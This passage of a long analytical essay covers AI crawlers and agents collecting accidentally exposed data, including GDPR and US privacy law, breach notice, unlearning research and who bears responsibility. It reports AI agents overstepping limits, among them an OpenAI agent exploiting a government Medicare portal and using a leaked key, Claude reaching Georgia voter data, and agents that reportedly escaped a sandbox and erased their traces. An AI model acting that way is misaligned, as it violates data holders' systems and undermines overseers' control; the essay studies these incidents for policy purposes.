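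**Necessity.** The firm has to show that no less intrusive method would achieve its aim equally well. The draft recommends choosing sources by precise criteria instead of crawling everything, and filtering out recognisable items such as social security numbers. In June 2025, CNIL, the French regulator, similarly advised developers to set their criteria in advance, leave out sites that object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, and delete irrelevant personal data once they notice it.

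An AI firm does not need the private messages of a sex doll manufacturer's customers to train a chatbot. The firm could answer that the necessity requirement applies to the dataset as a whole, and that a large dataset will always contain some unwanted files. This argument may justify the size of the crawl, but it is a poor reason for not filtering the collected data.

Finally, the interests and rights of the people whose data the firm collected must not outweigh the firm's interest. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, what could happen to those people and what they could reasonably expect. Under Opinion 28/2024, one relevant fact is whether they know that their data is online.

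Under the draft's rule of thumb, people who made their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it. If a site blocks scraping and tells its users so, they can't be expected to foresee scraping for AI. A missing robots.txt file is not consent.

The draft comes closest to addressing unintended exposure in its list of safeguards that can tip the balance back in a firm's favour. One is to exclude data on open sites when people "cannot be considered reasonably aware of the accessibility". The EDPB had somewhat different situations in mind, such as a social network that sends a scraper more data than its users can see, but the description fits the 302.ai logs well. A firm could choose other safeguards instead, though it would be hard to find one that helps these people as much as leaving their messages out.

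For the leaked logs alone, the balance therefore seems to go against the firm. It is less clear whether a regulator would assess the logs separately or as part of the whole crawl, in which they might be one file in a billion. The draft allows firms to consider the dataset as a whole when deciding whether they must notify people individually, but it includes no similar provision for legitimate interest.

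A developer that uses somebody else's crawl is still subject to the test. The draft treats the organisation that scraped the data and the developer that trains on it as separately responsible for what each does, unless they planned the work together. LAION-5B's creator told a patient that the hosting website was responsible for the medical records in the dataset, but the website could at most have been partly responsible.

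### A proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may soon write legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the provision would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on this ground, without asking for consent. Many already do so, but whether this is legal has been disputed. The European Commission proposed the provision in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' compromise text of 21 May 2026 deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but the position they adopted on 21 October restored it.

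None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation". The change might matter less for exposed data than that phrase suggests, because the Commission's version kept the balancing test. A firm would be more certain that training is a legitimate interest, but it would still have to weigh that interest against those of someone who never meant to publish the data.

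### Health, politics and other sensitive data

Some kinds of data require more than a favourable balance. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sex life, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and a few other matters unless one of its exceptions applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but a crawler can't get it. Another, which seems well suited to web data, covers data that is "manifestly made public by the data subject".

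The exception applies only if the person the data describes made it public, which rules it out in most cases of unintended exposure. If a hospital misconfigures its server and exposes patients' records, the exception does not cover those records because the patients did not make them public. It would not cover them even if the hospital had published them deliberately.

The EU's highest court reads the exception narrowly. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that people do not manifestly make sensitive data public just by visiting a website that reveals it, such as a dating site. Pressing a "like" or "share" button counts only if they had knowingly chosen, for example in their settings, to let an unlimited number of people see the result.

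By that standard, the Grok users who pressed a share button without any warning about search engines had probably not made their medical questions public. ChatGPT users who ticked the "discoverable" option came much closer to making facts about themselves public, but they could not make that choice for a relative whose illness they had described.

In the same case, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies even if only one item is sensitive. Taken literally, this would make almost any large crawl of the web unlawful.

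### "We can't tell a mistake from a publication"

AI companies reply that nobody could apply such a rule at the scale of the web. Common Crawl alone has archived more than 250 billion pages, and a crawler cannot check who put each one online or whether they meant to.

In GC and Others (2019), the EU's highest court considered search results that linked to sensitive information about people. It held that the prohibition on processing such information applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator had to act when someone asked it to remove a link, but did not have to check every page in advance.

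In its draft, the EDPB suggests that AI developers may sometimes rely on this reasoning. The sensitive data has to be incidental and hard to detect beforehand, and the activity has to resemble a search engine's. Developers also have to filter before and after collecting, delete sensitive data as soon as they find it, and stop the finished model from revealing it. A court in Cologne went further in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In that urgent case, it held that the prohibition would not cover stray sensitive data about other people until they asked for its removal. But Meta was using posts from its own platforms, and had told users in advance and let them object, whereas the people in a leaked database get no warning or chance to refuse.

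*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Privacy World, praises the EDPB for admitting that a developer may not know what it has collected, but complains that the EDPB's requirements don't always reflect this. The deletion duty does, because a developer that misses sensitive data at first has to delete it only once someone identifies it. The complaint is stronger against the duty to show that the filters are effective, since a developer that doesn't know what it collected can hardly prove what the filters missed.

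The firms are right that a crawler often can't tell whether a page was published by mistake, as with a résumé or a shared conversation that looks like a blog post. But a developer doesn't usually need to know that. It can check whether a file contains private details about a private person and, if so, leave it out, no matter who put it online or why. A scanned passport is a poor choice of training data even if its owner posted it. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its filter makes this kind of distinction, between private individuals, public figures and fictional characters.

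The scale of collection also weakens the firms' case, because a company that makes billions of requests knows that some of the files it receives will be leaks, even if it can't say which. Researchers have found working access keys and identity documents in public training sets, so no large developer can now claim to be surprised by them.

Quebec's rule against collecting data when in doubt is too strict if it applies to every page, because nearly every page raises some doubt. It is more reasonable for file types and locations where leaks are common, such as database exports, open storage buckets and folders of scanned documents. A firm that excluded these would lose some useful public data, but very little of the ordinary prose that language models are trained on.

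### American exemptions for public information

A firm in the United States faces much looser rules. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and these typically exclude "publicly available information". Virginia's definition covers government records. It also covers information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" is lawfully available to the general public through widely distributed media, from the person it describes, or from someone to whom that person disclosed it. The exclusion does not apply if that person had restricted the information to a specific audience. California's law has similar wording.

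This definition favours the collecting firm in two ways. It depends on what the firm could reasonably believe, whereas the European exception depends on what the data subject did. It can also cover information that someone other than the data subject made available. A firm could argue that a customer disclosed an address to a shop, the shop's server made it public, and the firm had no reason to suspect an error.

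The exemption probably doesn't cover most mistaken exposures. A patient who tells a doctor something in confidence has restricted it to a specific audience, and an open bucket that nobody has linked to is hardly a widely distributed medium. It is also harder for the firm to argue that the data was "lawfully" made available if the holder broke a security or health-privacy law by leaving it open. But a reasonable belief might still protect a firm that found the same record on an ordinary, linked page, at degree 1. Courts have had few chances to decide these questions.

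Under the reasonable-belief test, once a holder or a data subject has told the firm about the mistake, the firm can no longer claim to believe that the information was meant for the public. The contents may rule out that claim even without a warning, since few people would believe that a list of patients and their diagnoses was published on purpose.

If the exemption doesn't apply, what the law requires depends on the kind of data. Virginia and many other states require a business to get consent before processing sensitive data such as a medical diagnosis, and a crawler collects data without consent. For ordinary personal data, these laws mostly give people the right to see it, delete it and opt out of its sale. Unlike in Europe, a firm doesn't need a legal ground before collecting it. People usually can't sue under these laws. California lets them sue a business that failed to protect their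 data over certain breaches, but that right doesn't extend to suing a business that scraped it.

### When an agent fetches a single file

Under the GDPR, retrieving or consulting even one person's record counts as processing. The EDPB draft covers only the collection of training data, however, so it doesn't apply to agents. The law firm Slaughter and May mentions in *Caught in the web* (2026) that the French regulator published guidance on agentic AI systems in the same month.

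Several of the objections to bulk crawling are weaker for a single fetch. An agent that opens one document to answer one question has a definite purpose and affects few people. If it discards the document afterwards, the data doesn't end up in a model, where it would be hard to remove. A regulator weighing interests would normally treat this more leniently than a crawl of the whole web.

But the firm also loses its two best arguments when an agent collects the data. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its training was not intrusive because it did not target particular people. An agent asked to find out about a named person does target that person, and could answer the request from a single leaked medical file. The firm also cannot say that there was too much data to check, because the agent reads the document in order to use it, and a model that can summarise a patient's file can also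 recognise it as a medical record.

The AI firm's obligations also depend on who decided on the search. If a company uses an agent to research its own customers, the company is probably the controller and the AI firm may only be its processor. If the AI firm set up the search as a test, as in many of the cases disclosed in 2026, the firm is the controller. When a private individual asks a chatbot a question, the GDPR may not apply to the individual, because it exempts purely personal activities, but that exemption does not cover the company providing the chatbot.

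The lenient treatment also depends on the firm using the file only once, but the KAUST tests showed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reusing fetched pages for other users. If one of those pages is somebody's exposed record, the firm is keeping a copy for its own purposes as well as helping the person who asked, and it must justify that too.

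## What must each side do once an exposure is found?

A data holder that learns of an exposure has to close it, work out who took copies and tell the people affected. An AI firm that finds somebody else's data in its records has to decide whom to tell and what to delete. Most of the legal duties fall on the holder. The fullest record of how the two sides behave in practice comes from Australia, where in November 2026 a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about OpenAI's agent and the Medicare statistics portal.

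### Ninety-seven days in Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from those documents:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
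| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts date the access to 18 June. It happened between four and five in the morning in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so time zones probably explain the difference.

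OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days. For up to 54 of them, its security team had apparently not noticed the incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing old training and evaluation runs and found it. Without that attack, the company might never have looked. The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI knew about the access and had not told the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, admitted this to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*).

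An early notice based on partial information can be wrong. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company's public statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left its passwords unchanged. The sender should still give early notice, but should state what has not yet been checked and correct any errors quickly.

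The government took the other 14 days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, at an address the agency keeps for security reports from the public. Staff found it in a daily check about 36 hours later, began checking the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The national cyber security coordinator and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. That is slow for a flaw that let an outsider run commands on a government server, although the agency had begun fixing and hardening its systems by that Monday.

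The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for using a public inbox, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The criticism is a little unfair, since security researchers are supposed to report flaws to such an inbox, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had exploited one. Phoning Australia's national cyber security agency, which takes reports around the clock, might have saved several days.

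OpenAI's statement also covered three other Australian agencies. In one case, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. A collecting firm will often face the same uncertainty. It doesn't have to resolve this before notifying the holder, since the holder can decide whether the access was a problem once it knows what happened.

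### Georgia kept quiet

Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, report that Anthropic notified the White House and the Georgia Secretary of State's office, which held the data, weeks before the story came out on 25 October. A source told them that federal officials had urged Georgia to tell the public about the incident sooner, but that the state did not.

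That claim comes from one anonymous source, and Georgia had a reasonable answer: it believed there had been no breach, so it had nothing to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S. Officials Urged Georgia to Disclose Claude Data Query Sooner, Axios Reports* (2026) helps the state's case by reporting that Claude used a visitor token and had learned from an archived copy of a state web page how to request it. Still, the news broke nine days before an election, under headlines about a bypassed paywall. A short announcement in early October would have given officials more time to explain what had and hadn't happened.

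Anthropic had published its own account on 9 October, without naming Georgia. Neither that account nor the later coverage gives the date Anthropic notified the state, so it's unclear whether it was faster than OpenAI. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner".

Orr's promise covers only the time after a firm discovers an incident, so a firm that doesn't monitor its agents could keep the promise and still notify people months late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes unauthorised access by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which the company did not find until August. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but had missed a set that included this one. It later widened the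 search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### What breach-notice laws require

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. An accidental exposure, such as an open storage bucket, counts as a breach if it led to unauthorised disclosure or access.

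The 72-hour notification period starts when the controller is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. European regulators allow a short investigation first, but if an outsider sends clear evidence, the controller counts as aware as soon as it has that evidence. Leaving the outsider's email in a queue for validation doesn't postpone the deadline.

Australia's scheme is slower, giving an organisation that suspects a breach up to 30 days to assess it. If the breach is likely to cause someone serious harm, the organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. If the scheme had applied to OpenAI, its 29 days would have fallen just within the assessment period.

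Neither deadline seems to have applied to the Medicare or Georgia cases, because both laws cover only personal information and the agents apparently took none. The deadlines would have mattered at 302.ai, where the exposed chats included home addresses. American states also have breach laws, but many apply only to particular combinations of data, such as a name with a Social Security number, and could fail to cover an embarrassing conversation.

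A holder usually needs its access logs to decide whether it must notify anyone, so it should close the exposure and save the logs before it deletes or rebuilds anything. According to the FTC, SkyMed deleted its exposed database without taking these steps.

### Why the collecting firm may owe no notice

These laws place the duty to notify on the organisation whose security failed. A firm that copied an exposed customer list has not itself suffered a breach, even if it broke privacy law by collecting the list. It would have to notify if its copy then leaked. If it were the holder's processor, it would have to tell the holder, but a crawler's operator normally has no relationship with the holder.

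Article 14 of the GDPR comes closest to a general duty. A controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the data subject must inform that person within a month. The article doesn't require the controller to tell the holder of the exposed data, and it exempts cases where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. AI firms rely on that exemption for web crawls, but it would be a weak defence if an agent had opened one named patient's file.

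Security researchers report flaws through a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the owner privately, allows time for a fix and only then publishes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. That makes sense when a vendor has to write and distribute a patch, but a holder can close an open bucket in minutes, and strangers can copy the data until it does. Under the same custom, finders should stop once they have confirmed a flaw and take no more data than they need to prove it. The Medicare agent kept going after it got in, and searched system information and source code for its statistics.

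The custom doesn't oblige anyone to report, and a firm has reasons not to. Its notice is a written admission that its software reached the data, which a prosecutor or claimant could use against it. The German programmer whom a court fined €3,000 had reported the exposed database. A firm may also not know what data it has collected, and a company that crawls billions of pages can't write to every site. But once an employee has identified a particular exposure, sending a notice takes very little effort.

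*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and that the company disclosed neither incident until outside researchers uncovered them. According to the article, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose them.

### What counts as an AI incident

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents, whoever owns the data involved. The thresholds are high. California's law, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

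- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

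A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in certain ways, such as through a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same definition and sets a 72-hour deadline. *Media Monitor* gives the same thresholds for Illinois, which also requires an annual outside audit starting in 2028.

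The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar in one respect, because it counts breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including data protection, as "serious incidents". Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these without undue delay, along with deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that copied thousands of Europeans' medical records could therefore cause a reportable incident without physically harming anyone.

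None of the four cases of data retrieval disclosed in 2026 seems to meet any of these tests. The agents that reached Georgia's dashboard, the SEC and Census Bureau, the Medicare portal and Asymmetric's 55 websites injured nobody and are not known to have taken personal records. Of the US tests, the deception test fits best, because Asymmetric thought the agents had escaped their sandbox and erased their traces. Even if it was right, a regulator would have to find that looking up health statistics this way showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is more likely to meet that test, but it isn't a clear case either. It is also uncertain whether the European duty covers an internal model that its company never meant to release, such as the one in the Medicare case.

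Legislators wrote these laws for disasters, so the laws provide little information about the smaller failures that might precede one. Officials have had to use other powers. *Media Monitor* reports that several states, including Alabama and California, have demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection law. In Congress, Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter complaining of incomplete answers about its security incidents, including their disclosure to governments and affected parties. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A useful reporting rule would depend on whether an agent had entered a system without permission, because a developer can establish this long before it can total the damage.

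### Closing the source and clearing search results

Telling the right people doesn't remove any copies. The holder can close public access to its own server at once, and check this by requesting the old address from outside without logging in. It should also ask any company that caches its pages to delete those copies, because a cache can keep serving them, as Cloudflare did with the OBR's forecast.

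The owner of a leaked key needs to replace it, because deleting the page leaves the key working for anyone who has copied it. Many owners don't. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked keys, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid keys it had found in public in 2022 still worked. Replacing a key is the only step that makes every copy useless, including any in a trained model, and there is no equivalent step for a medical record.

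The next step is to remove the page from search results. A site's owner can use Google's removal tool to hide a page within about a day, but only for around six months. To keep it out of results permanently, the owner has to delete the page, put it behind a login or add a noindex instruction that crawlers can read. The owner has to ask other search engines separately. People in Europe can also ask a search engine to stop showing a page in results for their name, even if the site refuses to help.

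A search that returns nothing is weak evidence that the data is no longer accessible. Microsoft's Copilot could still open cached code after Bing had stopped showing it to people. The data holder should therefore also ask the main chatbots about the page, and repeat the test a few days later in case a fetcher is still using a stored copy.

### Archives and datasets

Only the organisation that runs an archive can delete data from it, and some archives are not built for deletion. Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but that the articles were still in its files. The archive's public search tool showed no captures for some of these publishers, so anyone checking there would have thought the removal had worked. Common Crawl's director told Reisner that the file format was meant to be "immutable". Common Crawl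 disputed the article, but a data holder would be wise to check the archive files as well as the search tool.

Curators of a dataset can publish a corrected version. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version eight months later with 2,236 links removed. It could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. A leaked résumé is unlikely to be easier to remove from circulation than material that is illegal to possess.

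The GDPR also gives the holder a role. Under Article 17, a controller that made personal data public and then has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants their copies and links erased. The access logs can also help the controller identify them.

An AI firm whose agent took the data has an easier task because it knows which run was involved. It needs to delete the retrieved files and the agent's transcript, which may quote them and could end up in later training data. If investigators need the transcript as evidence, the firm can keep one sealed copy.

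### Blocking a chatbot's answers

If the data has reached a trained model, the firm that runs the model can quickly add a filter to the model's output. In late 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements. A filter like this also blocks answers about everyone else with the same name.

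An output filter leaves memorised data in the model, and users may find another way to get it. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text, but slightly altered copies still got through, for example when the prompt was in capital letters. A filter on a company's servers also doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model that people download and run on their own computers.

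### Can a trained model forget?

The surest way to remove data from a model is to train it again without that data, but nobody will spend millions of dollars on this for one patient's file. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, known as unlearning. Ordinary training reduces a quantity called the loss, L, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. A simple form of unlearning adjusts the model to minimise

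L(text to keep) − λ × L(text to forget)

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, while the first term preserves its other abilities. The number λ, which sets the balance, must be large enough that the text can no longer be retrieved, but not so large that the model gets worse at everything.

Models that pass a simple test after unlearning often still hold the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The treated models kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers rounded the models' internal numbers to four bits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding undid much of the change.

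A little further training can also undo unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reversed leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. These studies mostly tested broad knowledge, such as facts useful for making weapons, or the contents of books and news articles. A single leaked record might be easier to remove, but a company that claims to have removed one should show that it stays removed after rounding and further training.

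More thorough methods take more computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first applied ordinary unlearning, then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. The copy learned the behaviour they wanted without inheriting all the knowledge that unlearning had left hidden in the model. On small language and arithmetic tasks, it resisted relearning as well as a fully retrained model did, using 60% to 80% as much computing. That is far too much to repeat for each person who asks.

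Even full retraining can expose deleted records if the old model remains available. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's predictions before and after retraining without certain records. The differences pointed to the deleted text and, in some tests, doubled the success rate of extracting it. A firm that removes someone's records therefore also has to withdraw the earlier version of the model.

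Commercial AI companies replace their models often enough to make this practical. They can filter a chatbot's answers now, leave the record out of the next model's training data and retire the current model on schedule, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The person may have to wait a year or more. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

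## How should responsibility be divided when either side could have prevented the harm?

Neither side can reliably undo the copying, so it matters a lot who should have prevented it. In most of the incidents described so far, either side could have. 302.ai could have closed its storage bucket, and a firm whose crawler found the bucket could have discarded the chat logs. Most people who write about the problem hold one of three positions: the data holder is responsible, the collecting firm is responsible, or each is responsible for what it could have controlled.

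### The data holder is responsible

Civil liberties groups argued this forcefully in 2018, after an incident in Nova Scotia, Canada. The province's freedom of information website published some answers for everyone and delivered others privately to the people who had asked. Some applicants had requested the government's files about themselves. Staff marked each document as approved for the public, for one applicant or not at all, but the system put them all in one database and numbered them in sequence. Anyone who changed the number in a public document's address could open a private one. A 19-year-old who wanted to archive the answers went through the numbers and downloaded everything. Police went to the family's home, seized computers and charged the teenager with unauthorised use of a computer.

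EFF (2018) wrote, "If anyone is to blame for this mess, it's Nova Scotia officials." The server required no password, and Google and the Internet Archive also seem to have copied some of the files. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, or CCLA (2018), wrote to the province's justice minister, quoting its privacy director, Brenda McPhail, who said this was "just someone changing a number at the end of a URL". The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC points out in *EFF White Paper Examines Nexus Between Cybercrime Laws, Human Rights & Security Researchers* that the downloader had little reason to suspect a mistake, because governments normally release such answers to the public. The authorities dropped the charges within a month.

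The province's privacy commissioner later agreed about the officials. *Investigation Report IR19-01* (Tully, 2019) found that the flaw was well known and the breach preventable. Staff had rated the project as low-risk partly because they trusted the vendors. They had also failed to complete a security assessment in time, although the government's security staff and the commissioner had both recommended one. An outside firm then found more than two dozen other weaknesses.

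Finding out who was at fault did not recover all the files. The police had seized the teenager's copies, but somebody else had downloaded 618 documents containing personal information over a theology school's guest wifi. When Tully reported, nobody had secured the computer used for that download, and the province had not notified an unknown number of people whose details were in the documents.

The general argument for holding the data holder responsible is that only the holder knows what it meant to publish, and it can usually make that clear with a password. If visitors had to guess, cautious ones would avoid doubtful pages, and a lot of valuable work uses pages whose owners would rather nobody studied them. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), filed for EFF, Mozilla and others in Amazon's case against Perplexity, gives examples. Reporters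 at ProPublica used a scraper to show that Amazon's price rankings hid the best deals from many customers. Researchers who sent automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to get a booking than identical guests with distinctively white names. Another brief in the case, described on a Knight First Amendment Institute page, warned that Amazon's interpretation of hacking law would discourage journalism and research.

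None of these examples involved leaked data, and the briefs are about hacking law. A legislature could protect ProPublica's scraper and still forbid an AI company from keeping someone's medical file.

The best objection to blaming only the holder is that each side has half of the information that would reveal the mistake. The holder knows what it meant to publish but not what it is actually publishing, while the collecting firm has the file but doesn't know what the holder intended. Blaming only the holder also gives the firm no reason to delete a file once it learns that the file was exposed by mistake.

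An open-web advocate can reply that the holder is still better placed to prevent the harm, since it can test its own server from outside at any time, while a crawler can't check whether the holder meant to make a file public. The law could also require a firm to delete a file after a warning, without making anyone guess what the holder intended.

But a holder can only warn a firm that it can identify, and EFF opposes some of the proposals that would make this easier. EFF (2026) accepted in a June article that AI bots can strain websites or even take them offline, but it objected to letting sites demand cryptographic identification from bots, because sites could then block researchers, archivists and anyone else who hadn't paid. It has also criticised a bill passed by New York's legislature that would make it illegal to crawl news websites anonymously. These worries are reasonable for small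 organisations and for people investigating powerful organisations, but less convincing for an AI company that makes billions of requests and could easily say who it is.

### The collecting firm is responsible

The case against the collecting firm starts from Nissenbaum's (2004) argument, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, that people share information in particular settings, each with norms about what is appropriate to share and who may pass it on. Contextual integrity means that information moves in keeping with those norms. This differs from the view, common in everyday arguments, that information is either secret or public and that anyone may use it once it is public.

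Applying the test means identifying who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, and the doctor may pass the details to a specialist. If the clinic's server then sends the record to a crawler, the record still describes the same patient and illness, but the recipient and the terms have changed. That violates the norms of medicine even though the crawler didn't bypass any barrier.

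The US Supreme Court relied on a related idea, "practical obscurity", in 1989. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal records of several brothers in the Medico family. The FBI released the records of the brothers who had died but withheld those of Charles, the only survivor. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gave the case its name, explains that the Court upheld the refusal even though the information was available elsewhere. Someone could have gathered it from courthouses and police stations, but only with a lot of effort, and a single computerised summary would have removed the protection that effort provided. The decision was unanimous, according to the US Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989).

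A file at an unlinked address is similarly obscure. Almost nobody will find it until a crawler copies it into an archive that anyone can search.

The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog apply these ideas to AI in *The Great Scrape* (2025). They point out that people use "public" to mean widely known, officially designated as public, or not private. Hardly anyone knew about the chat logs at 302.ai, and no authority had designated them as public records. A firm that called them public could mean only that they weren't private, which is what it would have to show.

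Xiao adds in *Bad Bots* that people post personal information in an environment of trust as well as obscurity. Xiao was writing about photos and other details that people put online themselves, but the argument about trust is stronger for customers who posted nothing and trusted a company with their messages.

EFF has argued that scraping is only automated browsing, because a person could open the same pages and copy them by hand. Solove and Hartzog respond that automation makes copying so easy that it becomes a different kind of activity. Clearview AI, for instance, could not have built its facial recognition database by hand. Their response works well for crawlers, but not for an agent that opens a single file, since a person could do that almost as easily.

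A more serious objection is that American law supports this position less than the 1989 decision suggests. The Court was deciding what the government had to release, not what a private party could do with information that had already been released. Three months later it decided a case about an accidental release, Florida Star v. B.J.F. A sheriff's department had left a police report containing a rape victim's full name in its press room. A trainee reporter copied the report, despite signs saying that such names were not public, and the newspaper printed the name. The department settled with the victim for $2,500, and a jury ordered the newspaper to pay $100,000. The Supreme Court overturned the jury's award, partly because the government could have protected the name by not releasing it.

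The signs in the press room were much like a robots.txt file, so the case is close to an exposure at degree 3. The Court put the responsibility on the data holder, but the newspaper had published a truthful report on a matter of public significance. An AI company that copied a customer list into a training set would find it harder to claim the same protection.

Another difficulty is that norms are often unclear. People disagree about how to treat old forum posts, for example, and no firm could settle the norms for every page it crawls. Solove and Hartzog accept that a total ban on scraping would harm search engines, journalism and research, and would favour large platforms that already have vast amounts of data. They would allow mass scraping of personal data only if it serves the public interest and has suitable safeguards. They admit that deciding which AI products serve the public interest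 would be contentious. A leaked medical record is a much easier case, because almost nobody thinks that a hospital's patients should supply training data without knowing it.

### Each is responsible for what it could control

Solove and Hartzog also fault websites that fail to protect people's data from scrapers. They compare such a website to someone who leaves the back door wide open, and they think some scraping is a data breach that the website should have foreseen. Data protection authorities have told websites to guard against scraping, and they maintain that privacy law still covers what scrapers take. On this view, the data holder is responsible for its settings and checks, while the firm running the crawlers or agents is responsible for what they request, keep and use.

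An English court reached a similar conclusion in Davies v. Mann (1842). A donkey's owner had tied its front feet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon coming downhill too fast ran it over. The owner won because the driver had a duty to drive carefully, even though the donkey should not have been left there. By the same reasoning, a data holder's carelessness doesn't entitle an AI firm to be careless.

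The main objection to sharing responsibility is that each party may leave prevention to the other. LAION's creators and the website that hosted a patient's records could each have said the other should act, and the patient would have been no better off. Society may also pay for two precautions when one would have been enough.

Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by giving each party specific tasks and letting victims claim full compensation from either one. The second problem depends on what the precautions cost and how well they work together.

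### Comparing the costs of prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers now call this party the least-cost avoider. If a holder could have set a password in ten minutes, and an AI firm would have needed a team of engineers to recognise the file, the holder should pay. This gives holders a reason to set passwords and spares AI firms from spending money on a problem that holders can fix for almost nothing.

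Calabresi's approach works best when one party can prevent the whole problem. A different test, the Hand formula, asks separately whether each party took enough care. It comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the resulting loss. The formula assumes that the precaution would prevent the accident. If it only works some of the time, the right-hand side should be the loss it can be expected to prevent.

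Two other companies were to blame for the barge coming loose, but its owner had left nobody on board to notice the leak and call for help. The court made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking, so even in the formula's original case, no single party had to pay for everything.

The following example uses invented numbers. A company has left a file of customer records open to the internet without realising it. If an AI firm collects the file, the total harm will be $2 million. The company could pay $60,000 a year to have its systems scanned from outside, and the scan would find the file before anyone collected it.

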